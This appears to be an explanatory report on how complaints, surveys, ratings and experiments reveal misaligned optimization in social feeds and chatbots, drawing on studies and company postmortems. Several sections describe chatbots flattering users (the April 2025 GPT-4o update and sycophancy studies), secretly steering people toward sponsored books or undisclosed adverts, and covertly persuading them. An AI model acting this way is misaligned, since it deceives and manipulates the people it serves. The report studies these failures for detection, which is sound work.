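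Commercial steering can be just as hard to notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Of those using an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot told to promote them. Only 22.3% of those chatbot users said they had noticed any bias, even though the researchers asked. Those who noticed identified the favoured books with 80.1% accuracy. A specific report from one of them would have been valuable, but a company waiting for complaints would have heard nothing from most of the people it steered. Chatbot users were also more satisfied than search-page users, though they may just have enjoyed the conversation.

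An alarm set for sudden changes can miss **slow drift**. If the platform's 2,000 weekly complaints grew by ten every week, each increase would be lost in the normal variation. After a year the platform would receive 520 more complaints a week, but a company that compared each week only with the previous month would never see a surge. Public incident databases have a similar gap. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the two it used define an incident as a single event, which makes cumulative harm hard to record.

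A trend in user feedback may reflect a change in who gives it. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common among rated Claude chats between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't attribute the rise to any one cause. Better models may have led to fewer ratings about basic failures, which would make everything else a larger share of the total. For example, if ratings about basic failures fell from 900 to 400 while the number of other ratings stayed at 100, those others would rise from 10% to 20% of the total.

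**Harms visible only across many users** may produce no useful complaints. In the salary example, if a chatbot suggests that a woman ask for $60,000, she can't know that it suggests an average of $63,000 to men with the same qualifications. Both figures look reasonable, and only a comparison of many answers would reveal the difference.

The painkiller rofecoxib increased the risk of heart attacks, but doctors had little reason to suspect it because heart attacks are common and many patients taking the drug were already at higher risk. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* estimates that health records could have revealed the problem in 2000 or 2001, about four years before voluntary reports did. The researchers knew which drug and illness to look for, so a search at the time might have taken longer. But the records included people who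 had never suspected the drug and people who had never taken it.

### From a symptom to the objective

Suppose complaints from a known group, together with a count of posts, establish that a feed now contains more arguments. The cause could be that people are arguing more because an election is near, that a filter has stopped working, or that the model is predicting users' reactions badly. Concluding that the feed has the wrong objective requires evidence that it would show these arguments even if all its parts worked as intended.

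Comparing two rankings of the same posts can rule out a change in what people post. The Twitter study mentioned earlier did this for political tweets. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) compared an engagement-based feed with one that used GPT-4 to rank antidemocratic posts lower. Average partisan animosity was 74.8 with the engagement-based feed and 69.3 with the GPT-4 feed, and people spent about as long on each. This is good evidence that the choice of objective can matter, but it doesn't show what any company's objective does.

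A company could go further by changing only the weight it suspects. In this invented experiment, it assigns users at random to three weights for replies:

| Weight of a reply | Arguments per 100 posts | Replies per user per day | Users satisfied with their feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.2 | 63% |
| 5 | 13 | 1.7 | 58% |
| 10 | 18 | 2.0 | 52% |

The higher weight produces more replies, as intended, but leaves fewer people satisfied. If the company kept raising the weight because replies were increasing, this would be strong evidence of misaligned optimization, as long as satisfaction fairly measured users' considered interests. If all three groups saw 18 arguments per 100 posts, the company should look for another cause.

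The browser experiment on X can't support such a strong conclusion. Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile political posts affect people's feelings, and they think ranking by engagement probably amplifies these posts, because political posts get more engagement than others. But they found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, so X's formula may rank political posts higher whether or not they are hostile. To test this, researchers would have to change the formula itself.

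Internal records can supply information that outsiders lack, such as the weights, the dates of changes, the results of earlier A/B tests and the measure the company used to decide that a new version was better. A memo could establish that a team's target was more replies, but not that this target caused the arguments, so the records are most useful alongside an experiment.

Testing a chatbot's objective means changing what its training rewards. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their study, 2,939 writers produced political opinions with and without AI help, and the AI-assisted writers seemed more opinionated to readers, among other distortions. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. The researchers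 then trained reward models, which score possible answers, on their data. These reduced the distortions that writers objected to, but also made writers less likely to accept the text. A company that optimized only for acceptance would therefore tend to keep the distortions. That would count as misaligned if the writers' objections reflect their considered interests better than their choice of text does.

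## What surveys of feed users have detected

A survey also reaches people who would never have complained. If researchers choose which posts to ask about, they can compare users' answers about the posts one ranking shows with their answers about the posts another would have shown.

### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

The most informative comparison so far is the Twitter study mentioned earlier, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which Smitha Milli and colleagues posted in 2023 and published in a journal in March 2025.

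In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension covered the page while it copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had picked for each person. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, with the two lists mixed in random order.

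For each tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about people on the left and right. They also said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no". Some people took part up to four times, for a total of 1,730 completed surveys.

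| Measure | Newest first | Twitter's ranking | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, from 0 to 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Reader's anger, from 0 to 4 | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Tweets hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Wanting such tweets, from −1 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

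The last column compares each difference with how much chronological feeds varied between participants. Most tweets weren't political, which keeps the averages low. Among political tweets, 62% of those Twitter picked expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feeds, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%. After reading Twitter's selection, participants felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

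The answers about whether people wanted such tweets are less dramatic. A "yes" counted as 1 and a "no" as −1, so an average of 0.47 means that "yes" answers outnumbered "no" answers by 47 percentage points. People still wanted far more of Twitter's political picks than they rejected. The picks did about five points worse than the newest political tweets, but across all subjects Twitter's ranking did about two points better than sorting by date. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it clearly beat sorting by date on time spent but barely beat it on what people said they wanted.

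Sorting by date has drawbacks too. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), these users' experience got worse, although Facebook made more money from them.

### Why the comparison says more than a complaint

When a user complains about angry political posts, the cause could be the ranking, an angry week in politics, or the accounts the user chose to follow. Milli and colleagues could separate the effect of the ranking because they collected each user's ranked and chronological lists at the same moment. The chronological list showed what the user's chosen accounts would produce without ranking.

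*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic tweets. But as Milli and colleagues point out, users may prefer the more emotional posts from the accounts they follow, including angry ones, and have no way to ask for only those. In that case, the algorithm would be giving them what they want. Asking users about each tweet tests this, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

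The audit can't show which part of Twitter's formula was responsible, because it compared two whole rankings without changing individual weights. Twitter's list could also include tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, while the chronological list couldn't, so this difference may explain some of the gap. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a large national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in that survey. The results cover only two weeks. The audit supports a charge of misaligned optimization for political tweets, but not for the feed as a whole.

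A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests a cause and avoids the problem of strangers' posts by considering only posts from accounts that participants followed. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and a language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers then calculated how well the two sets of values matched, on a scale from −1 (complete reversal) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect match).

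| Compared with the user's stated values | Average match |
|---|---|
| Values in posts from accounts the user followed | 0.30 |
| Values that X's ranking promoted among those posts | −0.15 |

People had chosen accounts that shared their values, but the ranking tended to promote posts that didn't match those values. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A repeat of the study found nearly the same figure for Democrats but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

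Epstein and colleagues suspect that counting replies as a sign of interest skews the feed. Both groups mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the match for replies was close to zero, and for Democrats it was slightly negative (−0.07). People often reply to disagree. X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and in the August 2026 weights the ratio was still ten to one. Such a formula would count an angry rebuttal as strong evidence that the user wants more similar posts. The explanation fits the figures, but the data on individual behaviour come from only 961 actions by 149 people, and nobody changed the weight to test it.

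The study also compared the ranking with users' beliefs about it. Republicans thought X promoted their values more than Democrats thought it promoted theirs, and X did promote Republicans' values more. But both groups overestimated how well the ranking matched their values, so complaints from these users would probably have understated the problem.

### Bad experiences on Instagram

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has surveyed its users for years, and some of the results became public through Arturo Bejar. He led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned to consult for Instagram from 2019 to 2021. While he was consulting, his team and Instagram's researchers developed a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. In October 2021 he emailed the results to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives, and two years later he described them to a US Senate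 subcommittee.

According to Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 51% of Instagram users said they had had a bad or harmful experience in the past seven days. Only 1% of those people reported the content, and only 2% of the reports led to its removal. For every 100,000 users, that gives:

| Outcome | Users |
|---|---|
| Had a bad experience in the past week | 51,000 |
| Reported it | 510 |
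| Got the content removed | About 10 |

A team that looked only at reports would have heard from one affected person in a hundred. The earlier British survey of children found a much higher reporting rate, 36%, but its question was probably different. A child who has reported one upsetting post out of 50 can truthfully say that they have reported harm, but if asked about a particular week, they would usually say they had not.

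In Bejar's account, whenever there was evidence of harm, Meta responded by talking about its spending on moderation and about prevalence, a platform's own estimate of how much viewed content breaks its rules. Prevalence can be very low while bad experiences are common, partly because it is a share of views and the survey result is a share of people. Suppose one view in 2,000 breaks a rule, a prevalence of 0.05%, and someone sees 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week. If the violations are scattered at random, the chance of seeing at least one in a week is 1 − (1,999/2,000)¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 50%. In practice the figure would be lower, because some people see many violations and others see none.

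The other reason is that much of what upsets people breaks no rule. Bejar's 16-year-old daughter posted about cars on Instagram, and someone commented that she should get back to the kitchen. In his email, which appears in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, Bejar wrote that this was "far from being policy violating" but had deeply upset her. The comment would count as a bad experience but add nothing to prevalence. He told Zuckerberg that the company didn't know what share of the content that people experienced as harassment, racism or misinformation broke its rules, and asked it to find out.

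Meta staff who ran an earlier survey, called TRIPS, wrote that the company sometimes defined a problem differently from its users, and that the way to check whether users noticed any improvement after a change was to ask them. Bejar complained that the company gave staff incentives to improve whatever it measured, and had set no goal for reducing the harms that teenagers described.

The 51% figure also doesn't establish that Instagram was optimizing for the wrong thing, because a cruel comment from a classmate can reach someone under any ranking formula.

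### How 24.4% became 13%

Bejar's email overstated the share of users aged 13 to 15 who had received unwanted advances in the past seven days. It gave 24.4%, but the corrected figure for all users of that age was 13%. The survey asked for age only in its second part, which went only to people who had reported a bad experience that week, so the 24.4% was the share among users of that age who had reported one.

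The two percentages are connected by a simple multiplication:

share of all users = share among those with a bad experience × share who had a bad experience

A result of 13% implies that about 53% of the age group had a bad experience, close to the 51% for users of all ages. The same email gave figures of 21.8% for being the target of bullying and 39.4% for "negative comparison", which means feeling worse after comparing oneself with others. These figures had the same flaw, and multiplying them by 53% reduces them to about 12% and 21%.

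The corrected figure is still about one teenager in eight in a single week. The uncorrected figure was nearly twice as high, and it went through company researchers to the chief executive. The mistake is easy to repeat because surveys often put follow-up questions only to people who answered "yes" to an earlier one.

### Complaints about posts that look harmless

During Bejar's first period at Facebook, his team let teenagers report what had happened, how they felt and how strongly. In half of what teenagers described as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked benign to the team. Most of the people who had posted it also saw nothing wrong with it, and 90% said they hadn't meant to upset anyone.

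A photo of five friends at a party breaks no rule and looks cheerful to a moderator, but it may be very painful for a sixth friend who wasn't invited. A moderator who dismisses her report because the photo is harmless has judged the post correctly but missed the distress she was reporting. Inspecting the image or checking it against the rules wouldn't reveal that distress.

The finding dates from before 2015, and the testimony doesn't explain how the team decided what looked benign. The finding also concerns intense experiences that teenagers chose to flag, so it can't be applied to complaints in general. But Facebook's later research is consistent with it. In data from 2018, users rated borderline content, which came close to breaking a rule, just as harmful as content that broke one.

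### Ranking by survey answers

If surveys can reveal a gap between what users click on and what they want, a platform could also use them to close it. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, moving the ones that person wanted to the top, and keeping the first ten.

The new lists contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's selection, and they left people happier. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The lists contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. Twitter's ranking had also shown people more of their opponents' views than the chronological list did, with 16% of its political tweets coming from the other side, compared with 11%.

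A small change to the method avoided much of this. Because people could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", many tweets tied, and the first simulation broke ties at random. If someone said "yes" to 13 tweets, four of them hostile to the other side, a random choice of ten would keep about three hostile tweets. Choosing the nine others first would keep only one, and the person would still get ten tweets they said they wanted. When Milli and colleagues broke ties this way, hostile content fell sharply and people didn't see a larger share of tweets from their own side. All these results come from a pool of 20 tweets, about half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get different results.

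A platform can't ask users about every post, so it surveys a random sample of users, trains a model to predict how anyone would answer about any post, and adds that prediction to the ranking formula alongside likes and replies. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) explains that hoaxes attracted many comments and reshares although people said they didn't want to see them. The company asked people whether they preferred a particular viral post to another post, and ranked the viral post lower when they preferred the other one. By 2023 it was combining predictions from behaviour with predictions from surveys, according to Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023).

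Facebook's "bad for the world" experiment, mentioned at the start, asked users about more than their personal taste. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), which draws partly on an internal summary, reports that posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world" rather than "good for the world". After the first version of the experiment reduced visits, the team applied a weaker penalty to a larger set of posts. This left more objectionable content in the feed, but people opened the app as often as before, and Facebook approved this version.

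A simple way to write such a penalty is:

score = Σ wᵢpᵢ − λq

Here q is the predicted chance that a user would call the post bad for the world, and λ is the size of the penalty. In the opening example, post A scored 0.20 and the more provocative post B scored 0.34. Suppose q is 0.05 for A and 0.60 for B.

| Penalty λ | Score of A | Score of B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.340 | B |
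| 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.280 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.185 | 0.160 | A |

With the weaker penalty, the formula still ranks B first, even though it includes users' opinion of B. Knowing that a company uses surveys in its ranking therefore reveals little unless we also know how much weight it gives them.

Facebook's choice is unusually direct evidence about an objective, because the company knew from its own experiment how the stronger version would affect both measures. A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That can be true even if a fall in visits is enough to stop a change. People who opened the app less often may also have missed things they valued, but the summary doesn't address this possibility.

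Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a more recent survey, shown between short videos, in which users answer "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale. Meta's older rules for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that, according to users, slightly more than half of the videos identified as matches weren't. Meta now trains a model on the answers, and PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that both the match with users' interests and retention improved.

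This survey detected a faulty proxy in a live system. But a video can match someone's interests and still be something they would rather not watch, such as a betting video shown to a person trying to give up betting. Meta's researchers have also developed a survey measure of whether a post makes people intend to come back, which *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, presents as an improvement on clicks and likes. Ranking a feed by those answers would serve the company's goal of retention, so whether a survey brings a feed closer to people's considered interests depends on the question it asks.

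### Surveys inside field experiments

Independent researchers can't change Facebook's ranking formula, but they can reorder a feed in the user's browser and then ask the user about the results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this for 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned each person to the platform's usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning, and another added reliable news.

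The researchers measured people's experiences with four questions from the Neely Social Media Index, a continuing survey by the Neely Center at the University of Southern California. Such a survey alone can show that users of one platform have worse experiences than users of another, but the two platforms may also attract different people, a problem that random assignment removes.

The alternatives made people slightly less hostile to the other party relative to their own, by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They also made people's experiences slightly worse, lowering the Neely score by 0.038 standard deviations. A typical person in the altered groups would score lower than about 51.5% of the comparison group instead of 50%.

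Most of the decline came from the version that added news and the one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that bad news and challenges to one's beliefs are unpleasant, and that these versions may have displaced posts people valued. The version with added news was also one of the two that reduced hostility most, so whether a platform adopted it would depend on whether it judged the version by hostility or by the Neely questions.

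The effects on time spent were small and mixed. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. X could apparently have made its users less hostile while getting more of their time, so commercial goals don't always require a feed that users don't want. However, the experiment covered only desktop computers, and only 3,739 people answered the last survey.

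Northwestern University (2026) describes a second experiment, which compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that reduced the influence of toxic posts and of people who post constantly. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

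Both experiments used survey answers to judge a ranking, not to produce it. Evidence on ranking a live feed by survey answers still comes mainly from Meta, which has a commercial interest in the result and counts retention as a success.

### How far to trust the answers

What people say in surveys about their past week online can be unreliable because they misremember dates, and a shocking message from last month can feel recent enough to count. TRIPS therefore included the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" and left those responses out of the weekly figure. Without that option, people with an older experience might have said "yes" to have it counted. The extra answer doesn't help with forgotten experiences, which would make the figure too low. Questions about a post that is still on the screen, like those in the Twitter audit and on Reels, avoid both errors.

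A harder objection is that people give answers that make them look good. This is partly why economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements. Someone who enjoys angry tweets may not want to admit it, and that alone could explain why participants in the Twitter audit gave lower ratings to the political tweets Twitter selected. But people worried about looking spiteful should also have rejected attacks on their opponents, and when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by participants' answers, these attacks remained about as common as before. Participants were evidently willing to ask for some hostile content if it targeted the other side.

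People who answer surveys may also differ from people who don't. Suppose a company asks 800 casual viewers and 200 frequent ones whether a video matches their interests, and 40 people in each group answer. If 40% of the casual respondents and 70% of the frequent ones say yes, the plain average is 55%. Weighting each group by its true size gives 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70%, or 46%. Meta makes this kind of correction for Reels, but it works only for differences the company can see. If annoyed casual viewers close the app without answering, even 46% is too high.

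The most serious weakness of the Instagram figure is the question's vague wording. A "bad or harmful experience" could be a threat or a tasteless joke, and the 51% includes both. The TRIPS questions were better because they covered particular problems, such as bullying or nudity, and then how intense the experience was for those affected. "Bad for the world" is even vaguer, since a conservative and a liberal could each apply it to the other's posts. Vague wording matters less in a randomized experiment. If both groups interpret the question in the same loose way, any difference between their answers must still come from the feed, even if neither group's percentage means much by itself.

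## What chatbot users' complaints and ratings have detected

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply are a one-question survey, and the question is even vaguer than "bad for the world" because users aren't told whether to judge the reply's accuracy, tone or usefulness. Companies use these ratings anyway, and they also receive complaints in users' own words. In several cases since 2025, a company has publicly explained what caused a wave of complaints, which makes it possible to check what the users got right.

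### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent information. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

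Changes that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is the primary signal plus the users' rating multiplied by its weight.

| Weight on ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
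| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | Candid |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 | Flattering |

If two changes each had the effect of adding 0.3 to the weight, a test of either one alone would find nothing wrong.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests run without users, generally looked good. But none of the evaluations that could block a launch tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who had talked to the model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

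The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage. Flattery produced by training on ratings will tend to score well on a test that counts ratings. The testers' remarks were vague, but they came from a different kind of judgment and so had a chance of exposing the problem.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, usage and user feedback had convinced it that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and thanked the people who had spoken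 up.

Ratings therefore helped cause the fault, and judgments that people put into words helped reveal it. How much the complaints contributed is unclear, because OpenAI mentions them alongside internal signals without separating the two. OpenAI also called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. Confirming it would require training a second model without the ratings and comparing it with the first.

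Even so, this case comes closer to misaligned optimization than any other here. The new version was better at winning users' approval, but OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

It is surprising that people complained, since a pleasant but harmful fault can make complaints fall. But the change was large and sudden, so users could compare the replies with those of the week before. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users, so even a tiny share of them could produce many complaints.

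Milder sycophancy existed before the April 2025 update without causing a similar outcry. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the update. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models said on average that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The complaints of April 2025 were a response to a jump in sycophancy, and they are much weaker evidence of its usual level.

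Users also disagreed about whether sycophancy was a fault. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns in about 9.5% of the discussions of ChatGPT it analysed. Some worried that the chatbot endorsed harmful thoughts, or that its praise was meaningless if it praised everything. Others valued the validation as emotional support, and some compared it to established psychotherapy techniques.

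### Whether users notice flattery

Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had told the flattering version to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. After eight rounds of conversation, compared with the other group, people who had talked to the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

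Participants used words like "objective" and "fair" about equally often for the flattering and critical versions. Neither version was objective or fair, because the researchers had told each which side to take. They had told the critical version to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", although the conflicts were ambiguous, so part of the gap in ratings may come from a reasonable dislike of unfair criticism.

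Naveed and Fain avoided this problem by including an ordinary version of the model, with no special instructions. The version told to put accuracy first earned less trust than the ordinary one (3.73 out of 5 compared with 4.26), as well as the lower ratings for respect and satisfaction described earlier. But the most sycophantic version was rated about as highly as the ordinary one. In separate tests, the researchers described 1,591 conflicts to each version twice, once from each side. The most sycophantic version told both sides that they were not at fault in 63% of the conflicts, compared with 25% for the ordinary version. A company that watched only ratings like these could have switched from one version to the other without noticing this change in behavior.

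Some people don't notice sycophancy even when they can compare two chatbots. In Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues' *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices solved problems with the help of a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Half said they noticed no difference. Others noticed one but attributed it to the task or to how they had phrased their questions. When the less sycophantic chatbot disputed one participant's mistaken theory about a machine-learning problem, the participant kept the theory and rated that chatbot as unreliable. In a company's records, this rating would look like a complaint about accuracy, even though the chatbot was right to dispute the theory.

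People detect sycophancy much better when a questionnaire asks about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots on statements about sycophantic behaviour, and highly sycophantic chatbots scored an average of 2.3 standard deviations higher than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of a less sycophantic chatbot about 95% of the time. Participants evidently recognized uncritical agreement, but a general rating of quality can still hide it, because someone who notices that a chatbot agrees too readily may also like it and give it a thumbs-up.

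### Ratings from real conversations

In an experiment, participants know that someone is studying them, and the conversation may not matter much to them. Sharma and colleagues instead used more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had chosen to rate, and found that potentially disempowering conversations received more thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true across topics, so the difference isn't just due to people giving higher ratings when they talk about, say, relationships. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply.

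How much danger such ratings pose in training depends on how a company uses them. Anthropic, which develops Claude, trains preference models to score possible answers. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of these models favoured disempowering answers. They wrote 360 conversations likely to lead a chatbot to give such answers, for example by asking it to make a personal decision for the user. Claude produced 32 answers to each, and the preference model picked the best. Picking from more answers, which gives the preference model more influence, neither reduced the share of disempowering answers nor increased it much.

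This is better than the raw ratings suggest, but it also means the preference model did little to discourage the behaviour. The conversations were artificial, and the AI model that classified the answers sometimes treated nearly identical advice differently.

Hidden persuasion could be harder still to detect from ratings or complaints. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, these participants' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

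These figures measure how far people's attitudes moved, not whether anyone noticed the persuasion. The effect could be small because people saw through the arguments, because the subject rarely came up, or because the arguments were poor. The shift was too small for people to notice in themselves, so a complaint would have to come from someone who noticed a pattern in the replies.

Two studies suggest that many people wouldn't notice a chatbot advertising to them. In the e-book experiment described earlier, Salvi and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the people whom a chatbot steered towards sponsored books noticed any bias. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one that labelled its adverts, or one that worked undisclosed adverts into its answers. The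 researchers concluded that people probably wouldn't notice the undisclosed adverts.

### Claude in August and September 2025

Users have been better at noticing when a chatbot stops working properly. In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, after the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs.

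The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for conversations of a different length. It lasted from 5 August to 4 September. InfoQ (2025) reports that in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models. The second, a mistake in some servers' settings, corrupted text as the model generated it. The third, a fault in the software that prepares the model's code for the hardware, disrupted the step that finds the most probable next tokens. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.

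Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline. One reason, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (Willison, 2025), is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a test that checks the final answer can miss them. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly when users hadn't submitted them as feedback. A submitted report therefore alerted the company to a problem and gave engineers an example to examine. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices about the incident, Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it find and isolate the bugs.

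Many users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately weakening Claude to cope with high demand. The company denied this and said that three bugs alone were responsible. Users had noticed a real decline, but by this account they were wrong about its cause. The account is detailed enough to be credible, but outsiders can't inspect the servers, and finding three bugs doesn't rule out another cause.

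### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The following spring, a similar suspicion about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, turned out to be partly right. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product, though the underlying models had not changed.

| Change | Purpose | What users noticed | Days until reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Shorter waits | The tool seemed less intelligent | 34 |
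| 26 March: old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour or more | Faster, cheaper restarts | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | 15 |
| 16 April: instruction to keep replies short | Less wordiness | Worse code | 4 |

The second change had a bug. The program should have deleted the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued the task but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic thinks the bug also caused some users to hit their usage limits sooner than expected, because the program had to reprocess text that it would otherwise have kept in temporary storage.

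The company's tests missed these problems for different reasons. They had shown that medium effort would make the tool slightly less intelligent, but Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the tool displayed its reasoning hid it in most of the company's own sessions. The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop in one test only when it ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation.

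The users' theory was roughly that Anthropic had deliberately and secretly made Claude worse to save money. Each part of that theory needs a separate verdict:

- **Claude had got worse:** This was right.
- **Anthropic did it deliberately:** This was right about reasoning effort, where the company knowingly gave up some intelligence for speed. The other two changes were also deliberate, but the damage they did was not.
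- **It did so secretly:** This was wrong about reasoning effort, because a message in the product had explained the new default. Some users may not have read it.
- **It wanted to save money:** This is unproven. Anthropic said it wanted to shorten waits and help people stay within their usage limits, but less reasoning also costs the company less.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports two explanations of the second change. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, gave an extreme example of the problem it was meant to address. A user who returned to a 900,000-token session after an hour could spend a significant part of their allowance on a single message. A Hacker News commenter suspected that speed was a convenient excuse for cutting costs. Both could be right, because reprocessing a long session uses up the user's allowance and costs Anthropic money.

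Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is compatible with the lower default if "model" means only the trained weights. But people using Claude Code experience the weights and settings as one product. Some users told Fortune that they felt "gaslit" by an early response implying that nothing was wrong.

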